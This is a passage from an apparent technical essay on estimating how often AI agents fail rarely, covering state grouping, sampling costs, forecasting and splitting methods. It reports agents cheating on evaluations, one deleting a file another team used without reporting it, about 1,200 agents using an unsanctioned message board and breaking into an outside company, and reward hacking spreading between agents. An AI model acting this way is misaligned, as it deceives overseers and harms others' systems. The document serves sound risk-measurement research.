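In closed test environments, software can do some of the grouping automatically. Ma and colleagues, who compared the actions that agents took from equivalent situations, first had to decide which situations were equivalent. Their program gives each moment in a run a description and merges the moments whose descriptions match. The description has two parts:

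| Environment | Present situation | Relevant history |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | The latest observation, the agent's location, the object it holds and the commands available | Objects it has moved |
| Everyday apps | Successful calls that changed data | Calls that returned information |
| Shopping | The page, product, view and selected options | Product pages and sections it has opened |

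The result is a graph in which each state is a point and each action is an arrow to the next state. In one household task, ten runs with 60 actions in total became a graph with 11 states and 14 distinct arrows. Unlike branches of a tree, runs that took different routes to the same situation met again at the same point.

Ma and colleagues used the graph to score how consistently an agent acted, and used that score to predict whether it would succeed at a task in at least half of its runs. In a random pair of one successful and one failed task, the successful one had the higher score about 81% of the time, averaged over the three models and three environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 73% for the best earlier measure of consistency and 77% for the agents' stated confidence.

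The best level of detail depended on the environment. In the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's figure fell from 91% to 81% when the program compared only action names. A large share of the steps were "go to", and the name alone doesn't show where the agent went. In the app tasks, where the names were more specific, ignoring the arguments slightly improved the predictions.

The agents failed in about 20–60% of their runs, so these results concern common failures. A description good enough to predict those may still merge histories with very different chances of a rare failure. For instance, the description leaves out the agent's reasoning, so it could merge two agents that are in the same folder with the same files after the same actions, even if only one has written that it intends to delete everything it does not recognize. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that merging distinct situations can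 distort their results.

An analyst can test a group by restarting the agent many times from each of two histories in the group and comparing the failure rates. For rare failures, this is as hard as the original problem. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 23,000 runs from each history, and those runs would test only one pair of histories in one group.

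### Measuring how alike two histories are

Bisimulation is a mathematical definition of when two states are equivalent. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) explains that two states are bisimilar if they bring the same immediate reward and lead to states that are themselves bisimilar. The reward here is a number attached to each state. If it is 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, bisimilar histories have the same probability of failing, and an analyst can merge them without error.

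Few real histories are equivalent in this strict sense, so researchers also use a distance that measures how far two states are from being bisimilar:

distance between two states = difference in immediate reward + γ × distance between the states that follow

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to differences in the distant future. The states that follow are random, so the second distance compares two probability distributions. Calculating it exactly would require the probabilities of every possible continuation, which grouping was supposed to make unnecessary.

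Abichandani and colleagues therefore learn a related distance from samples. They run an agent several times on the same task and compare the actions of two runs at each step. A language classifier scores each pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. A neural network then learns to predict from the text so far how much two future runs would disagree. Once trained, it does this without further runs.

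They used the prediction to train small models to behave more consistently. On one set of tasks, the measured disagreement between runs of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.672 to 0.317. On a harder set of customer service tasks, it hardly changed (0.873 before training, 0.875 after). Each test covered only eight tasks, with eight runs per task. On one of the customer service tasks, training made failures more frequent, and the agent's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

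The main problem for estimating risk is that disagreement does not measure danger. Two harmless ways of booking a flight may count as very different, and two commands that look equivalent to the classifier may delete different files. An analyst could put failure back into the formula as the reward, but the network would then need examples of failures to learn from.

Rare actions are also possible when the score is low. Abichandani and colleagues prove that if the expected total disagreement from some point onward is 0.1, the next action has at least an 80% chance of belonging to a single group of equivalent actions. The remaining probability, up to 20%, could include almost any other action, such as deleting a file, which the toy agent does at only 1% of its steps.

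### Learning a Markov chain from logs

An analyst who has chosen the groups still needs the probabilities of moving from one to another. The analyst can estimate them from a log of past runs by assigning each moment to a state, such as "searching", "editing" or "testing", and counting how often each state follows each of the others. If "editing" occurs 200 times and "testing" comes next 150 of those times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.75.

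The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Parhizkar notes that risk analysts mostly use these models for sequences of failures and repairs. Repeated multiplication gives the probability of being in any state after any number of steps, as in the toy agent's table of deletions.

A learned chain can estimate the probability of a failure that never appears in the log. If an analyst has 100 runs of the toy agent, there is a 90% chance that none of them failed. But the log contains 2,000 steps and about 20 deletions, so the analyst can estimate that the agent deletes a file at about 1% of its steps. The chain then gives a failure probability of about 0.0010, with a relative error (the standard error divided by the probability) of about 64%. Plain sampling would need about 2,400 runs to match that.

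The savings come entirely from assuming that a deletion is equally likely whatever came before. If the toy agent instead tended to repeat itself, so that its chance of deleting another file rose to 10% per step after two deletions, a chain that pools all the steps would still give a failure probability of about 0.001. The true probability would be 0.0071, about seven times as high.

Estimating a separate rate for each number of deletions would be more careful, but 100 runs of the modified agent would contain only about seven steps taken after exactly two deletions, too few to show that the rate had changed. The chain has the least data about the states closest to failure, where its assumptions matter most. Acosta and Siu avoided a purely Markov model of their crew for a related reason. They wanted the model to reflect some of the history that links one operator error to the next.

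### Milestones

Milestones are a simpler way to group an agent's histories. The analyst divides a task into stages and treats all runs that have reached the same stage as equivalent. For a programming task, the milestones might be finding the bug, writing a correction and passing the tests. The probability of completing the whole task is then a product:

P(success) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2 | milestone 1) × P(milestone 3 | milestone 2)

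Each factor takes fewer runs to estimate than the product because it is larger. The same method applies to failures. In the toy agent, the milestones are the first, second and third deletions. About 18.2% of all runs reach the first, 9.3% of those reach the second, and 6.0% of those reach the third. Multiplying the three gives 0.0010, the probability that a run reaches the third deletion.

This works only if the runs that start each stage represent the full variety of runs that reach it, because runs that pass the same milestone can have different probabilities of later failure. Suppose the analyst saves one run at its first deletion and another at its second, and restarts the agent from those two points. If the deletions happened at steps 5 and 10, the agent has plenty of time left for more deletions, and the estimate is 0.0024. If they happened at steps 15 and 18, the estimate is 0.0002.

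Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a milestone method for estimating how often an agent would complete tasks that it rarely manages. Højmark and colleagues (2024) compared it with plain sampling in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. The milestone method's estimates varied less but were biased, and on many realistic tasks they were too low because the method's assumptions were too restrictive. A second method, which used human guidance as a stand-in for the agent's own performance, underestimated success even more, on every task.

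The agents in those tests are now obsolete, but newer models do not remove the bias, because it comes from the method's assumptions. For example, an agent may complete a task by a route that skips a milestone, and the product gives that route no probability. More capable agents may find more such routes. If the task is dangerous, the analyst will then underestimate the risk. Højmark and colleagues recommended that later work draw on the wider literature on Monte Carlo methods, which includes ways to reduce variance without adding bias.

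### The "anything else" branch

An analyst can make any list of actions complete by adding a branch for "anything else". The probabilities then add up to 1, and the analyst can use sampled runs to estimate how often the agent takes that branch. But the branch has no definite consequences, so the analyst does not know what to simulate next. Without further information, the analyst has to treat its probability as lost and assume that the branch might always end in failure.

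A cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026 shows what such a branch can contain. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board. An analyst preparing a tree for one of these agents might have listed solving the task, giving up, or cheating, but probably not exchanging messages with hundreds of other agents, because the agents were not supposed to be able to communicate.

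The message board also undermined the groups an analyst would have listed. Once an agent had read the board, its next action could depend on what other agents had written, so two agents at the same stage of the same task could have had very different prospects. Their runs were also no longer independent.

The list of harmful outcomes can be finite even when the list of actions is not. In Acosta and Siu's analysis, the crew could get into trouble in many ways, but every history followed to its end finished in one of eight states, such as an overfilled steam generator or a warning that a critical safety function was in danger. He et al. report a similar suggestion from their survey, to go through each important piece of equipment and ask whether an error of commission could affect it.

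For an agent, the list might include deleting protected data, spending money without permission and accessing a computer system without authorization. In the July evaluation, agents also broke into an outside company's systems. An analyst who had never thought of a message board could still have put unauthorized access on the list, and that entry would have covered the break-in however the agents organized it.

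Such a list has to be broad, and the analyst needs a reliable way to detect each outcome. The analyst can then tell whether a completed run has failed, which is enough to count failures among sampled runs. But building a small tree requires merging unfinished runs that have the same chance of failing, and the list does not show which runs those are.

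## What does sampling whole runs show, and what does it cost?

Plain sampling needs no tree, only n independent runs of the agent and a count of those that fail.

### Why the number of paths does not matter

Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. If the failure probability is p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

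relative error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

The formula does not include the number of steps or the number of choices at each step. An agent that writes free text for 200 steps needs no more runs than the toy agent if both fail equally often. Each of its runs takes more computation, but the amount does not multiply with every step as the size of a tree does.

When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures:

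| Runs of the toy agent | Expected failures | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3% |

With 100,000 runs, the estimate would fall between about 0.0008 and 0.0012 in 95% of repetitions. The tree with a cutoff gave a much wider range from nearly a billion paths.

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the probability of the failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probability near one in 100,000 requires around a million samples. That would produce about ten failures and a relative error of 32%. Reducing the error to 10% would take ten million samples.

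### A test instead of a list of actions

An analyst who samples whole runs needs to recognize a failure afterwards, but does not have to list in advance what the agent might do. Yang and colleagues define failure as any yes-or-no property of the finished output, such as whether an agent's tool calls together deleted important data. If the analyst keeps complete records, they can later use the same runs to estimate the probability of a different failure.

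But the rarer failures are, the more accurate the test has to be. Suppose a test catches every failure of the toy agent but also flags 1% of its harmless runs. In 100,000 runs it would flag about 100 real failures and 1,000 false ones. Checking the flagged runs by hand would remove the false alarms but would not find failures the test missed. If the test misses half the failures, the estimate will be half the true value, however many runs the analyst adds.

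Audits of cheating on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, have produced very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites rates of 0.3% of logs from the US standards agency NIST and 3.4% of successful runs from another study. In Kouremetis's own audit, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating when the prompt did not forbid it. NIST warns that its transcript review tool may have missed some cheating, but missed cases cannot explain the whole gap, because the studies covered different models and did not all use the same denominator.

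### Failures common enough to count

Plain sampling works well for many of the failures that evaluators now measure. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

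The published rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. It ranges from 0.8% to 62.8%:

| Model | Cheating rate | Runs needed for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 438 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1,150 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 8,990 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 12,400 |

According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran every variant of a scenario five times, so there were at least 125 runs per model. If there were only 125, the relative error would be about 7% for the highest rate and 100% for the lowest. That many runs would be enough to distinguish the models with those two rates, but not to rank GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6.2 Sol. The average can also hide a problem confined to one scenario, because a model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

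The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also counted cheating, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the numbers for five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 and Claude Mythos Preview in about 37. If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the difference between 67 and 60, but probably not that between 67 and 37.

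### Failures too rare to count

When no run fails, the estimate is zero and the formula for relative error is no help. The analyst can still calculate a 95% upper limit in the same way as for a path that has not appeared:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By this "3/n rule", 300 runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the probability of failure. A bound of one in a million takes three million runs without a failure.

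Such limits matter for widely used systems. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, a failure in one message per million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

The cost depends on the task. One example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to test hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on it was $168 per run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at about $50 and 5 hours 18 minutes.

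| Upper limit on failure probability | Runs without a failure | Cost at $168 per run | Cost at $50 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $500 million | $150 million |

These figures are rough. The total cost depends on the mean cost per run, which a few very long runs could push well above the median. Even if every run were as fast as the quickest, three million runs would take about 1,800 years one after another, or 66 days with 10,000 running at once. For an agent whose runs cost ten cents each, however, reaching the one-in-a-million limit would cost $300,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

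The agent also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability were exactly one in a million, it would complete three million runs without a failure only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its failure probability would have to be about one in 13 million.

In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. By the same reasoning, the 95% lower limit on its chance of success is 78%. Twelve runs were enough to show a dangerous ability under the test's conditions, which included disabled safeguards and no defenders. That many runs would provide almost no information about a failure as rare as one in 10,000 runs.

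### Extrapolating to larger deployments

An analyst who cannot do enough runs might extrapolate from a smaller number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for models that receive many different queries. They estimate each test query's probability of failure, even when it is tiny, instead of counting failures. They then use the highest estimates to predict the failure probability of the worst query in a much larger deployment.

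Their method assumes a regular pattern among the riskiest queries: the negative logarithm of the failure probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 1%. The negative logarithm falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third, and the forecast continues the pattern:

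| Share of queries at least this risky | −ln(failure probability) | Failure probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest test queries. They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

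The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and that the pattern continues beyond the range of the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains how a rare kind of query can break the forecast. If one query in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million queries will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The riskiest queries in the test then provide no information about the riskiest ones in deployment.

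They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, but this training changes the system being assessed, and the largest model they trained had only 8 billion parameters.

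For agents, cost is a further obstacle. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword directly from the model. An agent's failure may become apparent only at the end of a run, so the analyst would have to estimate the probability for each task by running that task repeatedly. A hundred runs on each of 900 tasks would cost about $15 million at $168 per run. The method also extrapolates only from one task to another, so it can't help with the toy agent, which has a single task and fails because of its own random choices.

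So a developer can use this kind of forecast to see that a larger deployment will probably produce failures. A low forecast is much weaker evidence that the deployment will be safe, because the most worrying source of error, an unfamiliar kind of query, makes the forecast too low.

### Runs that affect one another

The error formula and the 3/n rule both assume that the runs are independent. Agents that share a memory, files or messages can fail together.

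In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the record marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time.

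Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are a better measure of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheating and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

If runs come in groups of m, and the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

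1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the analyst runs the toy agent 100,000 times in 1,000 groups of 100, and shared files create a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The factor is then 10.9, which raises the relative error from 10% to 33%. If all the agents in a group always failed together, the 100,000 runs would be only as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Correlation also weakens the 3/n rule. Three million runs without a failure, in groups that always fail together, would support a limit of only one in 10,000.

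Repeating the same tasks has a similar effect, even if the agents never communicate. Five runs of one scenario tend to be alike, so they provide less information about scenarios in general than one run each of five different scenarios.

Shared information can also change the failure probability itself. Runs in which Vaid's agents worked alone gave no indication of how often the same model would cheat after reading a teammate's work. More of those runs would only have given a more precise estimate of how often agents cheat when working alone.

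An analyst can avoid both problems by treating the whole group as one run, starting many groups separately, and counting the groups in which something goes wrong. By this standard, the agents that shared a message board in July 2026 were closer to one run than to 1,200. But testing a given number of 256-agent groups costs about 256 times as much as testing the same number of single agents. Vaid's 12 networks contained 3,072 agents, but they count as only 12 runs when studying a failure that spreads through a whole network.

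### What a count leaves out

A count of failed runs shows how often the agent fails, but not which safeguard prevented failure in the other runs or where a new one would help most. With a tree, the analyst can answer such questions by changing the probability of one branch and recalculating, as with ADAPT.

Suppose a safeguard blocks half of the toy agent's file deletions at random. An analyst who knows the agent's structure can change the deletion probability from 0.01 to 0.005 and calculate a new failure probability of 0.00013, about 7.5 times lower than before. Someone who knows only that 100 of 100,000 runs failed can't calculate the new probability, and would need about 750,000 more runs to measure it with a relative error of 10%.

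But the analyst can draw a tree afterwards from the sampled runs. In 100,000 runs of the toy agent, the expected numbers are:

| Stage | Runs that reach it |
|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 |
| First deletion | 18,210 |
| Second deletion | 1,690 |
| Third deletion (failure) | 100 |

This tree shows where runs turn toward failure, how often they stop before reaching it, and which routes are most common. It can also help show where to put a safeguard. For example, a check after the second deletion would interrupt fewer than 2% of runs but would come before every failure.

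The tree does not make the estimate more precise. Multiplying the shares of runs that pass from each stage to the next, as with milestones, gives 100/100,000 again, because the intermediate counts cancel. Pooling all two million steps, as in the Markov chain, would reduce the relative error from 10% to about 2%, but only by assuming that every step has the same chance of a deletion.

A tree built from sampled runs also has no branches for events that didn't occur in any of them. With 100,000 independent runs, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the probability of any particular missing branch. But many branches may be missing, and they may include the most harmful ones.

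The analyst also cannot predict the effect of blocking a branch by deleting it from the tree, because the agent may find another route. Kouremetis tested this by adding instructions not to cheat. The strictest version reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more. A tree drawn from the original runs would have shown how common web searches were, but not what the models would do when told not to search.

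The analyst can test the safeguard directly by restarting saved runs with it in place. If the analyst saved the agent and its environment whenever a run reached its second deletion, the 100,000 runs would provide about 1,690 starting points. About 100 of those runs went on to fail, and about 50 would fail with the safeguard that blocks half of all deletions. Restarting all 1,690 would be enough to detect that difference, but would not measure the safeguard's effect before the second deletion.

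## Can copying promising partial runs reach rare failures?

Only about 17 of every 1,000 runs of the toy agent reach a second deletion, so plain sampling uses nearly all its computation on runs that end safely. An analyst could abandon some of the harmless runs partway and put that computation toward continuing those 17 in many different ways.

In a method called splitting, the software copies partial runs that look closer to failure and divides each one's probability weight among its copies. Like a dynamic event tree, it starts several continuations from one saved state. The tree keeps growing as it branches, but splitting can discard as many partial runs as it adds, which keeps their number fixed however many actions the agent can choose from. Unlike the Exploratory Nuclear Tree Sampler, splitting doesn't change the agent's probabilities.

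### The weighted ensemble

Liu and colleagues applied a form of splitting called the weighted ensemble to language models. It dates from 1996, when Huber and Kim used it to simulate proteins binding to each other. The procedure is:

1. The program starts a fixed number of partial runs, N, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. The model extends every partial run by a set amount, such as four tokens. The weights do not change.
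3. The program gives each partial run a progress score, a number or label that says how close the run seems to the failure. It sorts runs with similar scores into the same bin.
4. It divides the N places about equally among the occupied bins. It fills a bin's places by drawing from the runs in that bin at random, in proportion to their weights, so it may draw one run several times and another not at all.
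5. Every copy in a bin gets an equal share of the bin's total weight.
6. The program repeats this until the runs are complete, then adds up the weights of those that failed.

Suppose the analyst starts 300 partial runs of the toy agent and sorts them after ten steps by the number of deletions. A typical result would be:

| Deletions so far | Runs before copying | Total weight of the bin | Runs after copying | Weight of each copy |
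|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 0.9067 | 100 | 0.009067 |
| 1 | 27 | 0.0900 | 100 | 0.000900 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0033 | 100 | 0.000033 |

A run with two deletions and ten steps left has a 9.6% chance of failing. Without copying, the single run in the last row would probably end safely and add nothing to the estimate. After copying, about ten of its 100 copies fail, and each failure adds 0.000033.

### Why any bins give the right average

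The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is the true failure probability. The argument uses the sum of each partial run's weight times its chance of eventually failing. At the start, every run has the same chance of failing, so this sum equals the failure probability.

Extending the runs does not change this total on average. A toy run with two deletions and one step left has a 1% chance of failing. After the last step, its chance of failing is 100% with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise, so the average is still 1%.

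Copying does not change the total on average either. Suppose a run has weight w in a bin with total weight W, and the program fills n places in that bin. The run has a probability of w/W of filling each place, and each place carries a weight of W/n. The expected weight of its copies is therefore

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

which is the weight it had before. When all the runs are complete, the total is simply the weight of the failed runs.

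The bins cancel out of this calculation, so the analyst can choose them by any rule that uses only what has happened so far. This is a large advantage over grouping runs with a fixed representative, where a bad group biases the answer. The method also counts, at full weight, runs that fail without passing through the expected stages, which multiplying milestone probabilities can miss.

But the bins do affect the variance. Liu and colleagues show that copying the runs in a bin adds a variance of

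(total weight of the bin)² / number of copies × variance of the failure chance among the bin's runs

If all the runs in a bin are equally likely to fail, the last factor is zero and copying adds no noise. The toy agent's bins meet this condition. If a bin mixes harmless runs with one that is close to failing, the program may discard that run or make many copies of it, so the estimate varies more from one trial to the next.

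### The toy agent in three levels

Splitting can also copy runs when they reach a level instead of at fixed times. For the toy agent, the levels are the first, second and third deletions. The software runs the agent 1,000 times and saves its state whenever a run reaches the first deletion. It then starts 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states and repeats the process at the second deletion.

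| Level | Partial runs | Share that reach it | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deletion | 1,000 | 0.182 | 182 |
| Second deletion | 1,000 | 0.0926 | 93 |
| Third deletion (failure) | 1,000 | 0.0595 | 60 |

As with milestones, the product of the shares is the estimated failure probability, 0.0010.

If the errors at the three levels are independent, their squared relative errors add up:

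relative error = √(0.0045 + 0.0098 + 0.0158) ≈ 17%

By comparison, 3,000 whole runs would produce about three failures and a relative error of 58%.

The 17% figure assumes that all runs that reach a level are equally likely to fail. Allowing for the different numbers of steps they have left raises the relative error to about 20%. Plain sampling would need about 25,000 runs to match that. Runs at the later levels start partway through, so the partial runs together take about 33,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for 3,000 whole runs.

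Copying partial runs saves more sampling as failures become rarer. If the toy agent failed only after five deletions, its failure probability would be about 1.4 in a million. Five levels of 1,000 partial runs each would give a relative error of about 42%, and plain sampling would need about four million runs to match that error.

These savings depend on counting deletions, which is a nearly perfect progress score for this agent.

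### Tests on language models

Liu and colleagues tested the weighted ensemble on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The model continued a story about a girl who finds a strange cabinet, and a classifier scored each 20-token continuation for toxic language. About a million plain samples gave an estimated probability of 1.24 in 100,000 for a toxic continuation.

Each version of the method had 40 trials, with 14,336 samples per trial. For the first eight tokens, the most successful version sorted the partial stories by the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. After that, it sorted them by the classifier's score.

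| How the program chose bins | Mean estimate | Relative error of one trial | Samples needed compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, then the classifier's score | 1.29 in 100,000 | 161% | 0.46 times |
| Classifier's score only | 1.86 in 100,000 | 386% | 2.6 times |
| At random | 2.14 in 100,000 | 565% | 5.6 times |

Plain sampling with 14,336 samples would have a relative error of about 237%. So the best bins roughly halved the number of samples needed, while the other two versions did worse than plain sampling. Although the method is unbiased, about nine in ten trials with random bins found no toxic story and wrongly gave an estimate of zero. A few trials gave very large estimates, which made the average too high.

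The twofold saving is a rough figure because the estimates varied so much. The reference probability is also uncertain. It comes from only about 13 toxic stories, which gives it a relative error of about 28%, so the close match between 1.29 and 1.24 is partly luck.

The classifier's score worked poorly on its own because it measures how toxic a text is already, not how toxic it is likely to become. In an example from another prompt, a story about a stubborn donkey scored −1.2 after four tokens and −4.1 after eight, which made it look safer. Its score then rose to 0.7, 6.3 and finally 9.3, above the failure threshold of 7. The activations can contain earlier signs that a text will become toxic, but reading them requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

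The second test used Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, and harmful requests that it usually refuses. Each trial had 1,024 responses of up to 256 tokens, and Liu and colleagues ran five trials per request. Their results for three requests appear below, with the standard deviation that plain sampling would have with the same number of responses:

| Type of request | Probability in 10,000 plain samples | Mean splitting estimate | Standard deviation with splitting | Standard deviation with plain sampling |
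|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0223 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 |
| Hate or harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0319 | 0.0076 | 0.0060 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |

Splitting clearly reduced the spread only for the rarest of the three failures. The other two were so common that 1,024 plain samples would have contained about 27 of one and 39 of the other. Five trials are too few to measure the spread well, but the pattern fits the theory that splitting helps little when failures are already common enough to count.

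The weighted ensemble also has an advantage when the definition of failure changes. In a third test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the runs finished and reused the samples. The best bins gave an estimate within about 1% of the reference probability. Two importance sampling methods, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and LMTailRisk, estimated only about 40% of it because their samples were concentrated on the original failure.

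### Learning a progress score

An analyst who does not know what progress toward failure looks like might learn a score from examples. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this by comparing a new case's activations with those of known safe and failed cases. It estimated how often a simulated population of mostly harmless users would get a model to break its safety rules.

The best score depended on the problem. A score that worked well for misread handwritten digits worked worse for language models. Another score produced estimates that differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average when at least one user in 1,000 was hostile. But the reference probabilities had a margin of error of about 28%, so the test cannot show that the method is accurate to within a few percent.

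The larger problem is that learning the score requires examples of failure. Wang and colleagues could collect many by deliberately attacking the model. An analyst studying a failure that has never occurred has no examples and would have to guess which other failures resemble it.

### Rare prompts and rare activations

Other researchers use levels to search for unusual inputs. They estimate a different kind of probability from the toy agent's failure probability, which comes entirely from the agent's own random choices on a single task.

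*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, which estimates how often random prompts cause extreme responses, such as ones that run to 20,000 tokens. It generates 1,000 prompts of 40 tokens each from random numbers and keeps the 10% with the longest responses. It makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting only those that keep the response above the current length threshold, until it has a new set of 1,000. It then repeats the process with a higher threshold.

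For Qwen3-14B, the first threshold was 330 tokens and the second was 562. In the third set, about 39% of the prompts led to responses of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.39, or 0.0039. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a medium reasoning setting, the estimated probability of reaching 6,000 tokens was 2.3 in 10,000. This estimate took 3,700 responses, and the same number of plain samples would contain fewer than one such case on average.

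Every response has a length, so length is a convenient progress score. The open-weight models always output their most likely token, so all the randomness in their results came from the prompts. Real users don't write prompts like these, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment. The estimates also depended heavily on which small model supplied the tokens. For Qwen3.8-27B, switching the small model changed the estimated probability of extreme repetition from 5% to 0.09%.

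Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to activations. Their method, GA-AMLS, estimates how often random input text would make a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. The progress score is that token's score minus the highest score of any other token. At each level, the program discards the activations with the lowest progress scores, copies the rest, and makes small random changes to the copies.

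Parulekar and Liu tested probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, on models with one to four layers. Their method often beat the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. But it is biased in practice, because it draws activations from a fitted distribution that only approximates the real one, and some of those activations may not correspond to any actual text. They leave failures that develop over several steps to future work.

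### Copying an agent in the middle of a run

None of these experiments involved an agent that uses tools, whose environment the software has to copy along with the text.

A coding agent may have edited files, installed packages and left programs running. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that the files and the memory of running programs have to match. If the software restores only the files, a running program may rely on file contents that no longer exist. If it restores only the program's memory, the files may have changed since that memory was saved.

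Copying all the memory and files each time is slow. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that agents explore fewer alternatives when they have to relaunch their tools every time they return to an earlier point. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last copy. In searches on software tasks, an average step changed about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files.

| System | Time to save a state | Time to restore it |
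|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox can also start up to 64 copies from one state, at about 0.6 to 5 milliseconds each. Dong and colleagues built it for search and for training agents, but splitting needs the same operations. Copying takes far less time than the agent usually needs to write its next action, so in a closed test environment, copying time is no longer a serious obstacle.

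Outside services are harder to copy. The software for running agents described in *Agent libOS* (2026) does not save the state of outside providers. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, gets approval and authorizes payment to a supplier. It then returns to the saved state to compare another supplier. The restored files do not record the first payment, so the agent might pay twice.

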